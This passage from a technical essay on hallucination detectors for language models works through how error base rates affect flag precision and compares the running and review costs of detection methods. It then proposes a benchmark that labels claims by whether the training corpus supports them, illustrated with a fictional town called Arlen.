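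These replies persuasively defend particular detectors, but not the whole field. Detectors that rely on confidence share a problem unrelated to length. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) examined hallucinations whose likelihood under the model was at least as high as that of a typical correct answer. Every confidence method it tested missed most of these hallucinations at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers. The method it proposed also raised more false alarms on the longest answers.

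### How many flags are right

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends on how common errors are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims, and a report contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. The detector flags 40 false claims and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are right, and it misses 10 false claims.

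If p is the share of claims that are false, r the share of false claims the detector catches and f the share of correct claims it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| False claims in 1,000 | False claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
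| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

Benchmarks usually have error rates like those near the top of this table. Half of HaluEval's questions and half of HaluBench's examples are hallucinations, as are 31% of AuthenHallu's. A detector that looks reliable on these benchmarks can annoy users with false flags when only one claim in twenty is wrong. For at least half its flags to be right in the third row, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 40 of the 950 correct claims, or 4.2%.

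The same arithmetic can make a detector seem to get worse when it has not. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as a judge, and 78% of its flags were right on HaluEval but only 48% on RAGTruth. Its recall was almost the same, at 87% and 86%. Based on the published figures, it wrongly flagged about 24% of the correct answers on HaluEval and 20% on RAGTruth. A smaller share of its flags were right on RAGTruth because hallucinations were rarer there, appearing in only about 18% of the answers.

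A developer therefore needs to estimate p for the intended use, preferably from a random sample of real outputs that people have checked. Test sets are a poor guide to this rate. Bang and colleagues note that HaluEval 2.0 consists of questions selected because models were most likely to hallucinate on them, so results on it may overstate how often models hallucinate in practice. The rate also depends on the model's settings. On that benchmark, one model's hallucination rate rose from 26% to 34% when it sampled each token instead of always taking the most probable one.

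Results on long inputs should also be reported separately. On TRIVIA+, Claude's F1 as a judge fell from 0.72 for documents of 1,000 to 5,000 characters to 0.62 for documents over 5,000 characters, which is only about two pages. The trained classifier's F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

### What a check costs

A probe can reuse activations the model already produces, while comparing answers requires generating additional answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu timed their methods with Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA. The times in the first three rows exclude the time spent extracting activations, about 10 milliseconds per prompt.

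| Method | AUROC | Added time per prompt | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the token probabilities | 0.62 | 2 milliseconds | 0 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's kind of probe | 0.75 | 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| DRIFT | 0.73 | 1.2 seconds | 0 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 | about 10 minutes | 10 |

SelfCheckGPT was the slowest and least accurate of these, but unlike the probes, it works on models whose weights are private. It would run much faster on better hardware, though it would still need the ten extra answers. Li and colleagues found that methods which generate repeated answers always needed the most computation. The extra answers helped little on ordinary questions but made these methods more competitive on reasoning and code.

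A detector's running time doesn't account for the expense of labeling and review. Probes need labeled examples, and new ones when the model or the subject changes. People also have to read the flagged claims. In the example with 50 false claims, a reviewer reads 135 flagged claims to find 40 errors, or more than three for each error. A detector that costs more to run can therefore cost less overall if it raises fewer false alarms.

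### A benchmark for agreement with the corpus

Almost no benchmark labels outputs by whether they agree with the model's own training corpus. HalluLens defines hallucination as disagreement with that corpus but uses Wikipedia as a substitute for it. HALoGEN comes closest, but Ravichander and colleagues traced errors after the fact and did not label a balanced set of supported and unsupported claims for testing detectors.

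Such a benchmark would need a model whose whole corpus is public, including the post-training data, such as Olmo 3. The model would write answers to ordinary questions, and annotators would split them into claims and search the corpus for each one, by exact wording and by meaning. A single label of "supported" or "unsupported" would lose too much. For the five Arlen documents, with the bridge opening in 1913, the labels might be:

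| Claim | Documents for | Documents against | Corpus label | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | 3 | 1 | disputed | no |
| It opened in 1913 | 1 | 3 | disputed | yes |
| It opened in 1932 | 0 | 4 | contradicted | no |
| Edith Marlow designed it | 0 | 0 | not found | yes |
| Thomas Reed designed it | 0 | 0 | not found | no |

Labeling whether each claim is true separately from whether the corpus supports it would show which of the two a detector responds to. Most claims in a real corpus are both supported and true, so the benchmark would need to include popular misconceptions, outdated facts and true claims that the corpus never mentions. It should also include unsupported details about familiar subjects and record which documents are copies.

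"Not found" is the hardest label to get right because the search may miss supporting text. If 5% of a model's claims lacked support, collecting 200 unsupported ones would take about 4,000 claims. Semnani and colleagues' annotators averaged 21 passages per claim in Wikipedia, and at that rate 4,000 claims would require about 84,000 passages. A web corpus would probably require more because it is far larger.

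Using invented facts would avoid this problem. A researcher could train a model on documents about fictional places like Arlen, deciding in advance what each document says and what all of them leave out. The researcher would then know for certain which facts are absent. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts in a similar way, though to study how models learn rather than to test detectors. But short, clean documents about fictional towns are not much like web text, so a detector would also have to pass the test on natural claims.

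On both sets, the benchmark should report how well length, wording and simple word counts from the corpus each perform on their own. Word counts were weak predictors of whether an answer was true in the RedPajama experiment, but they may be better predictors of support. A detector that uses a model's activations would have to outperform them.
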